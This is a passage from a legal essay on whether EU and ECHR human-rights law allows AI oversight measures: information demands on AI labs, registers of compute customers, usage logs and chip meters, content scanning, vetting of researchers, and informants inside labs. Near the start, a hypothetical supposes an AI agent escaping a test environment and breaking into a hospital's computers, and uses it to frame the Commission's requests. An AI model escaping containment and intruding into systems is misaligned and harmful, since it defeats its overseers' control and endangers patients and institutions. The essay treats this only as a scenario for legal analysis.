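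A company has to defend its secrets promptly, though. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask a company to mark the confidential parts of its documents and give reasons. If the company does not, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. When the Commission intends to disclose something the company considers secret, the company has one week to object, which is short for a small developer with thousands of pages of code.

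The freedom to conduct a business adds fairly little protection against supervision. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice held that authorities may restrict this freedom in many ways in the public interest. It upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to give other channels access for short news reports and charge them no more than the technical costs. Under that standard, a company that complained about the expense of answering the AI Office's questions would have little chance of success.

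An order to withdraw a model is different, because it could destroy a company that sells nothing else. The Commission would have to show why a smaller step, such as disabling one dangerous function, would not be enough. In practice, the freedom to conduct a business also protects small developers better than large ones. A rule that costs €2 million a year may be trivial for OpenAI but prohibitive for a firm with ten employees, and proportionality gives the legislature a reason to exempt the smaller firm if its models pose less risk.

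### Two requests to one laboratory

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a European AI company with 2,000 employees and breaks into a hospital's computers. The company already sells the model in the EU. The Commission suspects that the company ignored a known weakness in its test environment and considers two ways to find out.

The Commission could ask for the named model's training-run records, including the dates of the run, the compute used, safety test results, changes to the test environment and the company's report on the incident. The request is clearly connected to the duty to assess and reduce risks. It is also necessary, since only the company has the records and its own summary might leave out embarrassing details. Some files will contain engineers' names, which the company could replace with job titles unless the Commission needed to know who had approved a change. Article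 78 would protect the trade secrets. The company would have little ground for complaint, except perhaps about records that predate the model's release and have nothing to do with the incident.

The Commission could instead demand every message staff sent in a year. If each employee wrote 50 messages a day on 250 working days, the company would have to hand over 25 million. Few would concern the escaped agent. The rest would include sick notes, complaints about managers, plans to form a union and conversations with journalists. Some would be confidential advice from outside lawyers, which EU law protects from Commission investigators in competition cases.

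This request would most likely fail under Article 91 before a court reached the Charter, because the Commission could not show that all this information was "necessary" to assess compliance. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Commission had sent a cement producer a very long questionnaire about transactions in 12 countries over ten years, more than two years after its first inspections. The Court of Justice annulled the decision requiring answers because its reasons were too brief, vague and general. The company could not tell clearly what the Commission suspected, so neither it nor a court could check whether the questions were necessary. A request for a year of messages "to assess AI safety" would have the same defect.

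A court could easily find the Commission's demand for all staff messages disproportionate, even if the Commission explained it better. Staff keep a right to private life and correspondence at work, and the company cannot give up that right for them. The messages would also reveal sensitive personal data about health and beliefs, and employees who expected the Commission to read everything might stop warning each other about safety problems. A court might not find that the demand violated the essence of the right to private life, because a demand aimed at one company is narrower than the generalised access in *Schrems*.

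The Commission's strongest precedent would be *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), in which tax auditors demanded a copy of an entire server that several companies shared. The Strasbourg Court found no violation, even though the server also held private messages. But the companies had mixed their data in a way that the auditors could not easily separate, they could have the demand reviewed, the authorities kept the copy sealed while the complaint was pending, and no employee had complained. An AI company whose messages are sorted by team and date could offer a much smaller selection.

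The Commission may still have a good reason to read some messages. Official records might show only that a manager approved the test, while a chat shows two engineers warning that the agent could reach the internet. The Commission should therefore request the training-run records first, identify what they leave unexplained, and then ask for messages that could fill the gap. Here it might request messages about the test environment written by the test team, the security team and the responsible manager between the first design of the test and the company's public disclosure. That could reduce the number of people whose messages are requested from 2,000 to about 30, and the period from a year to a few weeks.

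Search terms can narrow the request further, but they need to be chosen carefully. When the Commission investigated Meta, Facebook's parent company, for possible competition offences, it asked for internal documents that contained certain words. Meta objected that the search would catch a lot of irrelevant and private material. After the president of the General Court, the EU's lower court, intervened, the Commission agreed to examine documents with sensitive personal data in a virtual data room, where only a few officials could view them, with Meta's lawyers present. The General Court upheld the request in 2023. For an AI company, the word "escape" would be too broad on its own, but the name of the test combined with "internet access" might work. The company could first try the terms on a sample to see how many irrelevant messages they find.

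The employees also need their own protection, because their employer may willingly give the Commission their messages if that ends the investigation sooner. The AI Act leaves EU data-protection law in force, so employees could complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The Commission should tell them what it has obtained as soon as this no longer endangers the investigation, and delete anything that turns out to be irrelevant.

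## Would registering computing customers and keeping their usage records pass?

The AI Office can question only the companies it knows about. A state could find others through the firms that rent out computing power, since a developer without enough chips of its own has to use one of them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these firms to check who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time to cover the most advanced projects but exclude most other customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a wider identity check that would cover foreign customers of American cloud companies, whatever they used the computers for.

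A European law could require computing providers only to identify their customers, or also to report the largest ones, keep usage records for everyone, or scan what customers run and write. Identity checks would probably survive a human-rights challenge, but general scanning almost certainly would not. Whether usage records would survive depends on what they contain.

### Names and addresses

An identity check by itself reveals to the state only that a certain person has an account with a certain provider. The closest precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Breyer v. Germany* (2020). German law required buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register their name, address and date of birth, and telecoms companies to store these data for the authorities. Patrick and Jonas Breyer complained that this violated their right to private life, but lost by six votes to one. The judges considered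 the interference limited and the safeguards sufficient, according to the Court's press release, *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards* (2020).

The stored data did not show whom the two men had called or where they had been. The Court also left Germany some freedom because European states had no common approach. EDRi's *ECtHR* (2020) counted 15 members of the Council of Europe that required registration and 32 that did not. Criminals could evade the rule with a foreign card or a false name, but the judges did not think this made registration useless. A government could give the same answer to an AI developer who objected that a dangerous group would rent chips through a front company.

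In *No right to anonymous communications?*, Breyer called the ruling a black day for whistleblowers, press informants and political activists, who often fall silent without anonymity. That objection is weaker for rented chips, because few people use them to talk to a journalist, but it still has some force. For example, an exiled programmer who trains a translation model for dissidents may have good reason to keep her name out of any database that her former government could hack.

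A law on computing customers would be safest if it collected no more than the German one did. The American proposal also covered payment details and the IP addresses from which customers log in. A year of those addresses can show when someone travels, so collecting them would make the measure a more serious interference on the Court of Justice's scale.

The law must also specify when officials may look up a name. In *Breyer*, people could turn to independent data-protection authorities and seek legal redress. Four months later, the German Federal Constitutional Court was stricter. It struck down several rules that let officials ask telecoms companies for subscriber data, and required a specific danger or an initial suspicion of a crime in most cases. An AI regulator in Germany probably could not search a list of data-centre customers without such grounds.

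### Who may open the register?

Some supporters of AI monitoring want the public to see who is buying large amounts of compute. The Court of Justice has twice rejected this kind of public access to company data.

*WM and Sovim* (2022) concerned registers of the people who ultimately own companies. An EU directive against money laundering, as amended in 2018, required member states to open these registers to everyone. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, describes how the Court compared this rule with the previous one, which required people to show a legitimate interest before they could see the data. The Court found that general access was not strictly necessary and declared the provision invalid. It conceded that "legitimate interest" may be hard to define, but did not accept this as a reason to give everyone access.

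Latvia went further, publishing online the names, identity numbers, contact addresses and holdings of every shareholder in a public limited company and letting anonymous users download the data in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this a serious interference, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), on the case known as *Jautiva*. The data reveal something about a person's wealth and investments, and anyone who obtains them can keep them and pass them on. The Court saw less harmful ways to fight money laundering and enforce sanctions, such as limiting access to people with a legitimate interest and, for sanctions, publishing data only about people on the sanctions lists.

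A public register of computing customers would have much the same defects. It would show which researcher had suddenly rented 5,000 chips, and that information could interest competitors and thieves as much as worried citizens. The state could instead publish totals, such as the compute rented in each country every quarter, and keep customers' names confidential. Germany's crop register already works roughly this way.

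A register closed to the public could still be open to some people outside government. In *WM and Sovim*, the Court accepted that journalists and civil-society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in ownership data. An organisation that investigates dangerous AI projects could claim a similar interest, though it would probably have to explain what it was looking for.

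The Tax Justice Network regards these rulings as a "weaponisation of privacy". It argues that owners get limited liability in return for some transparency, and that the Court has undone this bargain. Even if the argument holds for shareholders, it doesn't apply well to someone who rents a computer, because the state has given that person no special privilege.

### Reporting only the largest customers

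A threshold keeps the authorities from seeing most customers' usage. A customer renting ten thousand chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A doctoral student renting eight of the same chips for that month would use less than a thousandth as much. The provider would still have to measure both customers' usage, but it already does so to bill them.

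The report would show that a named customer had used a lot of compute in a given period. The customer will usually be a company, so the effect on anyone's private life would be small. The Belgian tax case is a close precedent for a duty to report one's own plans or those of a client. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), the Strasbourg court accepted that lawyers must report clients they suspect of money laundering. The duty had exceptions for legal defence, and the head of the local bar screened the reports. If lawyers can have such a duty, a data-centre operator can hardly claim that its relationship with customers is too confidential for one.

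In *Michaud*, the Court accepted the word "suspicion" because lawyers could be expected to understand it. A duty to report "high-risk" computing customers would be easier to challenge. An engineer at a small hosting firm has no training in recognising a dangerous AI project, and might report customers because of their nationality or because they ask for privacy. A set number of computing operations would be a much better criterion, and the law could add a few others that a computer or a clerk can check, such as a payment from a company on a sanctions list.

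A developer can stay below a threshold by renting a third of the chips it needs from each of three providers. The authorities could only notice this by adding up usage across providers, and if they did so for every customer, they would hold a usage register of the whole market. They could instead have providers report only customers above a tenth of the threshold, and add up those reports. This would still miss a developer who spread its usage evenly across 20 providers, but it would make evasion more laborious without covering small customers such as students. A much lower threshold would extend the rule to small-scale training, and so to a great many harmless people.

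The law would also need to let customers explain their computing use. A weather service or a drug company may use huge amounts of computing power without training anything dangerous. If the authority deletes reports of such use once it has understood them, the scheme looks much like the part of the air-passenger system that survived in 2022.

### Usage records of every customer

A duty to store everyone's usage records resembles data retention much more closely than a duty to register customers does. But the retention judgments rest mostly on the ePrivacy Directive, which covers publicly available communications services, and renting out chips does not normally count as such a service. The directive's scope can change, as it did on 21 December 2020, when a new definition brought in webmail and messaging apps. Until then, only the GDPR had governed their providers' scanning for abuse material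 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026, recitals). A cloud company that offers both email and rented chips may therefore have to follow different rules for each.

The GDPR is not much easier for a government to satisfy, given the Court of Justice's ruling in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). French law also required hosting companies to keep data about their users, and the Court held that the GDPR, read with the Charter, prohibits a general and indiscriminate duty of this kind as well. The Court also applied the Charter's tests of necessity and proportionality in *Jautiva*, another GDPR case. The choice of statute affects which exceptions are available but does not let a state store revealing data about everyone.

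The answer depends on whether the usage log allows precise conclusions about a customer's private life, as phone records do. An entry recording that a customer used 64 chips from 3 to 17 March allows no such conclusions, because it doesn't show where she was or whom she knows.

If a more detailed log recorded every login, a year of entries would show when a programmer working alone sleeps, which day of the week she keeps free and when she stopped working for a month. The IP addresses she logged in from would show where she had travelled. File names could be more sensitive, because a folder called "HIV clinic, patient interviews" would reveal the research topic and possibly somebody's illness. Detailed records of a website hosted on the same servers might identify its visitors.

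The Strasbourg Court would probably accept a log that records only how many chip-hours each customer used. In *G.S.B. v. Switzerland* (2015), Switzerland had given the American tax authorities the details of a customer's account at the bank UBS. The Court found no violation, partly because the information was purely financial and revealed little about the customer's identity as a person. Records of chip-hours are comparable. But the Swiss authorities had responded to a request by sending data about customers who met certain criteria, and had not collected the details of every bank account in the country.

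The Luxembourg judges would want to know why the state needs records of every customer when it could have reports on the largest ones. A government could reasonably answer that an investigator who learns of a secret project in June may need to know what a small front company rented in January, which reports on the largest customers would not show. But tax law already makes businesses keep their invoices for years, and a computing invoice often shows the type of chip and the hours. The government would have to explain what its new log adds to the invoice, and if it adds only more detail, that detail is what makes the measure hard to defend.

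A law would have the best chance of surviving a human-rights challenge if it limited the log to the customer, the type and number of chips, and the total used each week or month. The provider should store the log separately from login data and anything the customer uploads, and hand over an entry only after an independent body has approved a reasoned request. The storage period would need evidence to justify it, such as how long such projects usually take to be discovered.

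### Chips that report only a number

Some researchers want to build the measuring into the hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, in a form that inspectors could later check against the developer's records to test whether the developer had described the run truthfully. Shavit designed the procedure to keep the model and its data confidential. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, described a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could enforce a limit on training compute, or prove a claim about a run, without disclosing other details of the run.

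A simpler version would be a meter that reports only the amount of computation. If that worked, an AI developer could cite it under the necessity test as a milder alternative to any more intrusive scheme. She would argue that the state wants to find large training runs and can do so with a meter, without her login times.

Customers who rent chips already have a sound objection to detailed logs, because a milder alternative exists that needs no special hardware. The provider's billing system already counts chip-hours, and a threshold report based on that count would give the authorities little more information than a secure meter would. A provider could falsify its bills, which a secure meter would make harder, but a state worried about this could audit providers first.

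Special metering hardware would add more where developers own their chips than where they rent them, because no cloud provider is already measuring their use. For the same reason, the meter would be a new interference. It would still be much milder than stationing an inspector at the company or searching its servers, and a court could well expect the legislature to consider metering before choosing either.

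Whether a court would insist on secure meters instead of logs depends mainly on whether such meters exist. The less harmful means in *Jautiva* were ones that Latvia could have adopted at once. Most chips already in data centres were not built to send trustworthy reports to a regulator, and replacing them would take years. A government does not have to wait for the technology to be invented, but it would be in a weaker position if secure meters were on sale at a tolerable price and it had ignored them because it could see more in logs.

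The authorities also cannot tell from a number alone whether a chip was used for a dangerous model or a weather forecast of the same size, and someone must eventually connect the chip to its owner. The meter would therefore replace the general collection of usage records, but the authorities would still need to question a developer whose total was unusually high. The law should also specify what the device may report. If the authorities can update the software remotely, a new government could change a chip that sends a single number so that it sends file names.

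### Scanning what customers run or write

The most intrusive option is to have providers search customers' programs, files and messages for signs of a prohibited AI project. Unlike a usage log, such a search processes the content itself. A provider looking for training code would have to examine a hospital's patient data and a novelist's drafts to confirm that they contained none.

The Digital Services Act is already an obstacle in EU law, because it forbids states to impose a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court of Justice likewise ruled that a court could not order a social network to filter all its users' stored content for pirated music. Preventing a catastrophe is a weightier aim than protecting copyright, and the EU could amend the Act, but a new law would still have to comply with the Charter.

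The EU's long dispute over searching private messages for child sexual abuse material shows how difficult that is, even for an aim that nobody contests. From 2021, a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive let messaging and webmail providers search voluntarily. The European Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026), and the exception expired on 3 April. A new one followed in July and lasts until 3 April 2028.

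The July regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Providers must use the least intrusive technology available. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the text means. A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the provider reports it.

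How often such software gets it wrong is surprisingly hard to establish. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives these rates for 2024:

| Provider | Error rate | What the provider counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after users appealed |
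| Yubo, a social app for young people | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | None | Too little data to calculate a rate |

Meta's figure leaves out mistakes that users did not contest, so it cannot be compared with Google's. Google's result comes from matching files against known images, which is the easiest task. Yubo's software is used to detect new images and adults who approach children, and it was wrong far more often. A search for secret AI training would resemble Yubo's task, because the code and data of a prohibited run look much like those of a permitted one.

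The rates also describe only the items the software flagged. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or roughly one in 370,000. Prohibited AI projects would presumably be rare too. If software checked a million computing jobs, including ten prohibited ones, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand lawful jobs, investigators would get about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

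The Commission concluded that it had too little data to say definitively whether the exception was proportionate, but added that there were "no indications" that it was not. This is an odd defense, because the state has to justify an interference. The Commission did point to thousands of identified children and millions of removed images, and no scheme for finding AI developers has a comparable record.

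Negotiations on a permanent law were still deadlocked in early December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports, from a leaked German diplomatic cable, that at least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches limited to known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

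The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a leaked proposal by the Irish Council presidency would drop the explicit protection of encryption from the voluntary scheme (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German lawyers' association fears that this would permit scanning messages on the user's device before they are encrypted. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the July regulation stays in force.

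None of this permits a provider to search for AI developers. The July exception covers only child sexual abuse, so a provider could not rely on it to scan private messages for talk of training runs. A legislature would also find a new exception harder to justify, because possessing abuse images is a crime, whereas nearly all training code is lawful, and software cannot tell from a few files whether the model will be dangerous.

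A scanning duty would also conflict with encryption. Some data centres offer chips that keep a customer's data encrypted even during processing, so the provider cannot read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. Providers would have to withdraw this protection from everyone to comply, so the duty would be open to the objection that succeeded in *Podchasov*.

A much narrower search might pass. If thieves had stolen a dangerous model, providers could compare stored files with the model's digital fingerprint and learn nothing about files that did not match. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld an EU rule that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads for copyrighted works, on the understanding that platforms need not judge for themselves whether content is unlawful. Matching a fingerprint requires no such judgment, although a thief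 could avoid a match by altering the model slightly.

When a project is unknown, the state would do better to start with a particular customer. A threshold report or a tip might show that a newly founded company had rented thousands of chips and lied about the purpose. A judge could then order the provider to preserve that company's files and let investigators examine them, without giving them access to other customers' data.

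## Would vetting and watching individual researchers pass?

States could watch the people who know how to build advanced AI instead of the machines they use. The top AI companies employ so few technical staff that a government could vet each person before they start a job, record where they go afterwards or place an informant among them. Any of these measures would reveal far more about a person's life than counting chip-hours would.

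Vetting researchers would be hard to defend in a European court unless it covered only a few jobs. The Netherlands has spent four years trying to design a check on researchers who work with sensitive technology, and in June 2026 its government concluded that the broad version was not feasible. Using secret informants requires safeguards similar to those for wiretaps. Surveillance of one suspect, based on specific evidence, has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

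### Who the Dutch bill would screen

The Dutch plan addresses attempts by foreign states to obtain knowledge through researchers and students. *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, a bill that the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) published for consultation in April 2025, would require universities and research institutes to identify which parts of their organisation work with sensitive technology. Anyone who wanted to do research, teach, study or give technical support in those parts would first need a government decision that national security was no obstacle. The bill exempts most bachelor's students, and the ministry did not intend to screen people who already worked or studied there.

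The bill's list of technologies includes machine learning, deep learning, generative AI, general-purpose AI, reinforcement learning and natural language processing, which make up most of the field. But the bill generally excludes basic research with no specific application. To be covered, a technology must also have wide uses in vital processes or matters of national security, or be potentially essential to the armed forces, police or intelligence services. A doctoral student studying why neural networks learn would probably not need screening, but one building software to steer military drones probably would.

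The minister could consider only five factors:

- whether the applicant is under international sanctions;
- personal conduct and circumstances that raise doubts;
- ties to, or influence by, a state that is trying to acquire sensitive Dutch technology;
- relevant criminal offences;
- failure to cooperate with the screening.

The ministry planned to look back ten years. If the first check raised questions, officials could interview the applicant, search public sources or ask the intelligence services. They would have four weeks to decide and could take four more. The applicant would receive the reasons and could appeal to a court, but the university would learn only the result. The government would keep a negative decision for 15 years and delete the other data within two years.

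### Objections from universities and the Royal Academy

In their joint response, *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* (2025), Dutch universities call this screening bill unworkable, ineffective and disproportionate. They do not reject screening in principle, and they concede that they lack the powers and information to screen people themselves.

The universities' most practical objection is the number of people who would need screening. The ministry expected 8,000 screenings a year across the research sector, while the universities thought they alone might need several times as many. Research groups often share laboratories and equipment, so a university that could not separate the sensitive work would have to screen an entire department. Most applications would also arrive between May and September, and a foreign student could lose a scholarship or a room because of an eight-week wait.

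The universities also doubted that the bill would stop much. A rejected researcher could get the same knowledge through a European partner university, and the bill did not cover companies. Universities already turn away hundreds of researchers and doctoral candidates a year on security grounds without a screening law.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) objected in its *Consultatie Wetsvoorstel Screening Kennisveiligheid* (2025) that the assessment could extend to an applicant's social and scientific network, countries of residence, and risks connected with a partner, parents or children. It found the criteria so vague that people who pose no real risk might fail. It also considered compulsory screening of large numbers of students and researchers essentially in conflict with academic freedom.

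The law's vagueness could make it fail the legality test. A machine-learning researcher cannot tell from the words "personal conduct and circumstances" whether a brother's job at a Chinese technology company will count against her. A judge could not easily tell either whether an official had applied them correctly.

The bill would also let the minister process data about political opinions, ethnic origin, religion and health where necessary to carry out the law effectively. KNAW wanted a stricter condition, closer to the GDPR's requirement of a substantial public interest and specific safeguards. It also warned that universities might prefer candidates from "safe" countries, whose records are easier to check. A law that treats every nationality alike could still lead to discrimination in hiring.

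### What the official bodies advised

*Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), a letter to parliament of 11 June from the minister, Rianne Letschert, summarises the official advice. The advisory board on regulatory burden said that the ministry had not adequately shown why the screening was necessary or that research institutions could make it work. The education inspectorate, which would supervise the law, could not yet judge whether supervision was possible, partly because it did not know what "access" to a technology meant. Justis, the agency meant to carry out the screening, said it could do so if the law started small and was phased in, and if the agency had secure premises and enough money. Two judicial bodies supported the arrangements for appeals.

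The data protection authority was more favourable. According to the letter, its advice gave the minister confidence that the bill struck a good balance between screening and protecting private life and personal data. This would help the government in a privacy case, but a court would also ask how much benefit the screening brings. A screening agency can handle everyone's data carefully and still screen thousands of people for little benefit.

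### Why the government gave up on broad screening

Letschert tested the bill for effectiveness, workability and proportionality, and found that it met none of these criteria.

The bill did not identify precisely where screening was necessary, so it was not effective enough and would probably cover too many people. The letter adds that screening achieves little if only the university's staff are screened in a joint project with a company. The same gap would be serious for AI, since companies train most of the largest models.

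The plan was not workable because the government lacked people who understood both the latest technology and the security risks. The ministry's lawyers had also found that universities would have to publish their decisions on which of their parts were sensitive, which would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look. Letschert therefore wanted central government to make these decisions, but it did not yet have the experts.

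To be proportionate, screening had to impose a burden that matched the risk, and there had to be no milder measure available. Letschert described screening as a last resort for the gravest risks, where advice and the universities' own security policies are not enough. The letter says the burden cannot be fully assessed until the questions about effectiveness and workability are answered.

These criteria came from a minister, but they are close to the tests of suitability and necessity that a court would apply. If another European country introduced similar vetting for everyone who works on machine learning, a researcher could cite the Dutch experience as evidence that the measure was too broad. The government could reply that France and the United Kingdom already screen researchers in some form, so the Dutch difficulties may have come from the design of one bill.

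### Why nationality is not a way out

The Dutch coalition had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. That would have reduced the number of people screened, but Letschert told parliament that it was not legally tenable.

One obstacle is a 2016 EU directive on admitting foreign students and researchers, which exhaustively lists the conditions a state may set. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the state's own lawyer both doubted that the directive allowed compulsory screening before a residence application. The ministry also saw a risk that a court would treat screening during the application as a forbidden extra condition. The directive lets a state refuse an individual who threatens public security, but only if there are signs of a risk in that particular case.

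The other obstacle is the ban on discrimination. After the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching that could help Iran's nuclear programme, Dutch sanctions rules barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and courses. On 14 December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a finding that this was unjustified discrimination. The Dutch education ministry cites the ruling to explain why screening only people from "risk countries" would conflict with the ban. It adds that selecting people by where they studied would soon amount to indirect discrimination, because most students at a country's universities are its own citizens.

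A rule excluding Chinese citizens from European AI laboratories would be open to the same challenge. It would also miss much of the danger, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe a Dutch engineer or threaten the relatives of someone who has lived in Europe for decades.

Letschert is now considering a smaller scheme, and Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter of 30 October, confirms that the ministry is studying whether narrow screening is feasible. According to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), the list of technologies would become shorter and master's students might be exempt, though the minister could not yet say which fields would remain. The ministry is also considering requiring institutions to control access themselves instead. The Academy and the research funder NWO welcomed the narrower approach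 but still saw risks of discrimination and harm to academic freedom. Letschert hopes to report to parliament in spring 2027.

### Research security and Article 13

In May 2024 the EU Council adopted a non-binding recommendation encouraging member states to protect research from foreign interference. The legal scholar Raffaela Kunz describes the draft text in *As Open as Necessary?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The draft says research should be "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". It names AI among the critical technologies and asks governments for national action plans and advisory centres. It also says that research funders should examine projects that raise warning signs, and that institutions should separate sensitive laboratories and data from the rest.

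Kunz accepts that espionage is a real problem, but argues that vetting international students or restricting collaborations affects both individual and institutional academic freedom under Article 13 of the Charter. Kunz concludes that such measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and that universities must have a decisive role in designing and applying them. If a court agreed about the universities' role, Letschert's plan to let central government choose the sensitive departments would need strong safeguards for the universities' influence.

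Kunz also argues that, under the research-security agenda, governments value science mainly for its economic and political uses, and that the state's duty to protect universities from threats "from any source" should cover this threat too. That would extend the case law considerably. A court can strike down a vetting law, but it would struggle to decide when a government values science for the wrong reasons.

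Researchers already feel some effects of the existing policy, which relies on advice and self-regulation. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a companion letter to the one on screening, reports that some institutions see the policy as a limit on academic freedom because it affects whom they can hire and work with. But a growing number also see it as protection, for example against covert influence on their researchers. A government could likewise argue that modest vetting protects researchers at an AI laboratory that a foreign intelligence service had tried to infiltrate.

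### Vetting for a few sensitive jobs

Vetting can be lawful. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), a carpenter lost a temporary job at a naval museum next to a naval base after a security check based on a secret file held by the police. The Strasbourg Court found that the check interfered with his private life but was justified, because Sweden had wide discretion in protecting national security and its system contained enough safeguards. The Court has since become stricter about secret surveillance, but a state can still check people before giving them access to military secrets.

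The closest equivalent in AI would be a job with access to the files of a model that could attack power grids or help design a virus. A company might have 40 people in such jobs and 2,000 other employees. Vetting the 40 would be much easier to justify than vetting everyone who uses machine learning, especially if the law named the kinds of access that required vetting.

Excluding someone from a whole profession would need stronger reasons. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the Strasbourg Court considered a law that kept former KGB officers out of many private-sector jobs. It found discrimination in connection with the right to private life, partly because the law did not properly define which jobs it covered. A researcher who failed a security check should therefore lose access to the dangerous model but still be free to write software elsewhere, for example for a bank.

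The purpose of the vetting also matters. The Dutch bill concentrates on deliberate misuse, and the method used to choose which technologies it covers generally left out the risk of technical failure. Many supporters of AI monitoring worry that a well-meaning researcher will lose control of a model. Officials may be able to trace payments from a foreign government, but they have no comparable record to show who will be careless. They might instead look at what the researcher had written about AI and hold a dislike of regulation against her. Screening people for their opinions would also interfere with freedom of expression, and it would be a poor way to predict accidents. Requiring two people to approve every dangerous experiment would probably reduce the risk more, and officials would not need to keep a file on either person.

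Keeping a list of researchers and following their movements would be harder still to defend. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), the police entered a human-rights activist in a surveillance database that alerted them when he bought train or plane tickets. The Strasbourg Court found a violation because the order governing the database was secret, so nobody could know why the police registered people or how long they kept the data. The draft treaty provisions on monitoring the whereabouts of former AI researchers would at least need a published law stating who can be monitored, why, and how long the data is kept. Even then, a government would have to justify following someone only because of a former job.

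### An informant inside the laboratory

An intelligence service might prefer to place an agent inside an AI developer. The Strasbourg Court dealt with this practice on 17 February 2026 in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, which Vassileva (2026) analyses. Bulgarian rules let the security service place "agents on cover" in public bodies, companies, associations and the liberal professions. These agents may not use covert surveillance equipment. In 2018 the government widened the list of possible targets and dropped the requirement that the organisation consent.

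Green Alliance, an environmental association, challenged the rules and did not have to prove that an agent had joined it. The Court held that the rules themselves interfered with the association's rights under Article 8 of the Convention. An agent could read its stored correspondence and would have long-term access to its offices, which count as its "home". The government suggested that people could sue the agents, but the Court found this unrealistic because those affected had no lawful way to learn about the agents.

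The Court unanimously found a violation. The right-hand column below applies its findings to AI laboratories by analogy.

| Matter | What the Court found in Bulgaria | What a law on AI laboratories would need |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | In theory, any person or private organisation could be a target, even without unlawful conduct | A defined danger or offence, and facts that connect it to the laboratory |
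| Approval | The service decided internally | A decision by a judge or another independent body |
| Duration | No limit | A fixed period, with a new examination before any extension |
| Information collected | No rules on storage or processing | Rules on use, sharing and deletion |
| Supervision | Only general oversight of the service | An independent body that can examine each deployment |
| Notice and remedies | No notification, so no realistic claim for damages | Notification when it is safe, and access to a remedy |

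Suppose a security service wants to place an engineer in an AI company with 300 employees because it suspects the company of hiding a prohibited training run. The judge should first ask what evidence supports the suspicion. Unexplained chip purchases and a warning from a former employee would be a reasonable start, but the company's size or ambition would not. The judge should also ask why an inspector could not request the training records instead. A good answer would be that the company had already given inspectors false records.

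Even with approval, the informant would pick up irrelevant private details, just as the Commission would if it read every staff message. The service would need instructions to leave these details out of its reports, and someone outside the service would have to check that it did. At a university laboratory, an informant could also make students afraid to discuss unpopular ideas, which would raise the issue of academic freedom.

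A service could recruit an existing employee instead of sending its own. If the service directed what the employee collected, a court would probably require comparable safeguards, because the company would be just as exposed. An engineer who reports a danger without being asked is different, because the state has placed nobody inside the company.

An informant also must not incite the crime. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover police officers persuaded a man with no criminal record to supply heroin, and the Strasbourg Court found his trial unfair. If an informant proposed an illegal training run and talked hesitant colleagues into it, the state could hardly use the resulting evidence to convict them.

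Good rules may still have little effect in practice. Bulgaria's government told the Court that it used these agents only exceptionally and as a last resort, but the rules gave outsiders no way to check this. Vassileva expects the judgment to change little in Bulgaria, which has a long record of avoiding reforms the Court's judgments require.

### What an employer may do

AI companies have their own reasons to watch their staff. An employee could copy a model's weights and sell them to a criminal group. The Convention does not bind private companies directly, but it requires states to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

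The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A sales engineer had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for just over a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him. The Strasbourg Court's Grand Chamber found a violation by 11 votes to six because the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his private life. He knew about the ban, but those courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his messages and read their content.

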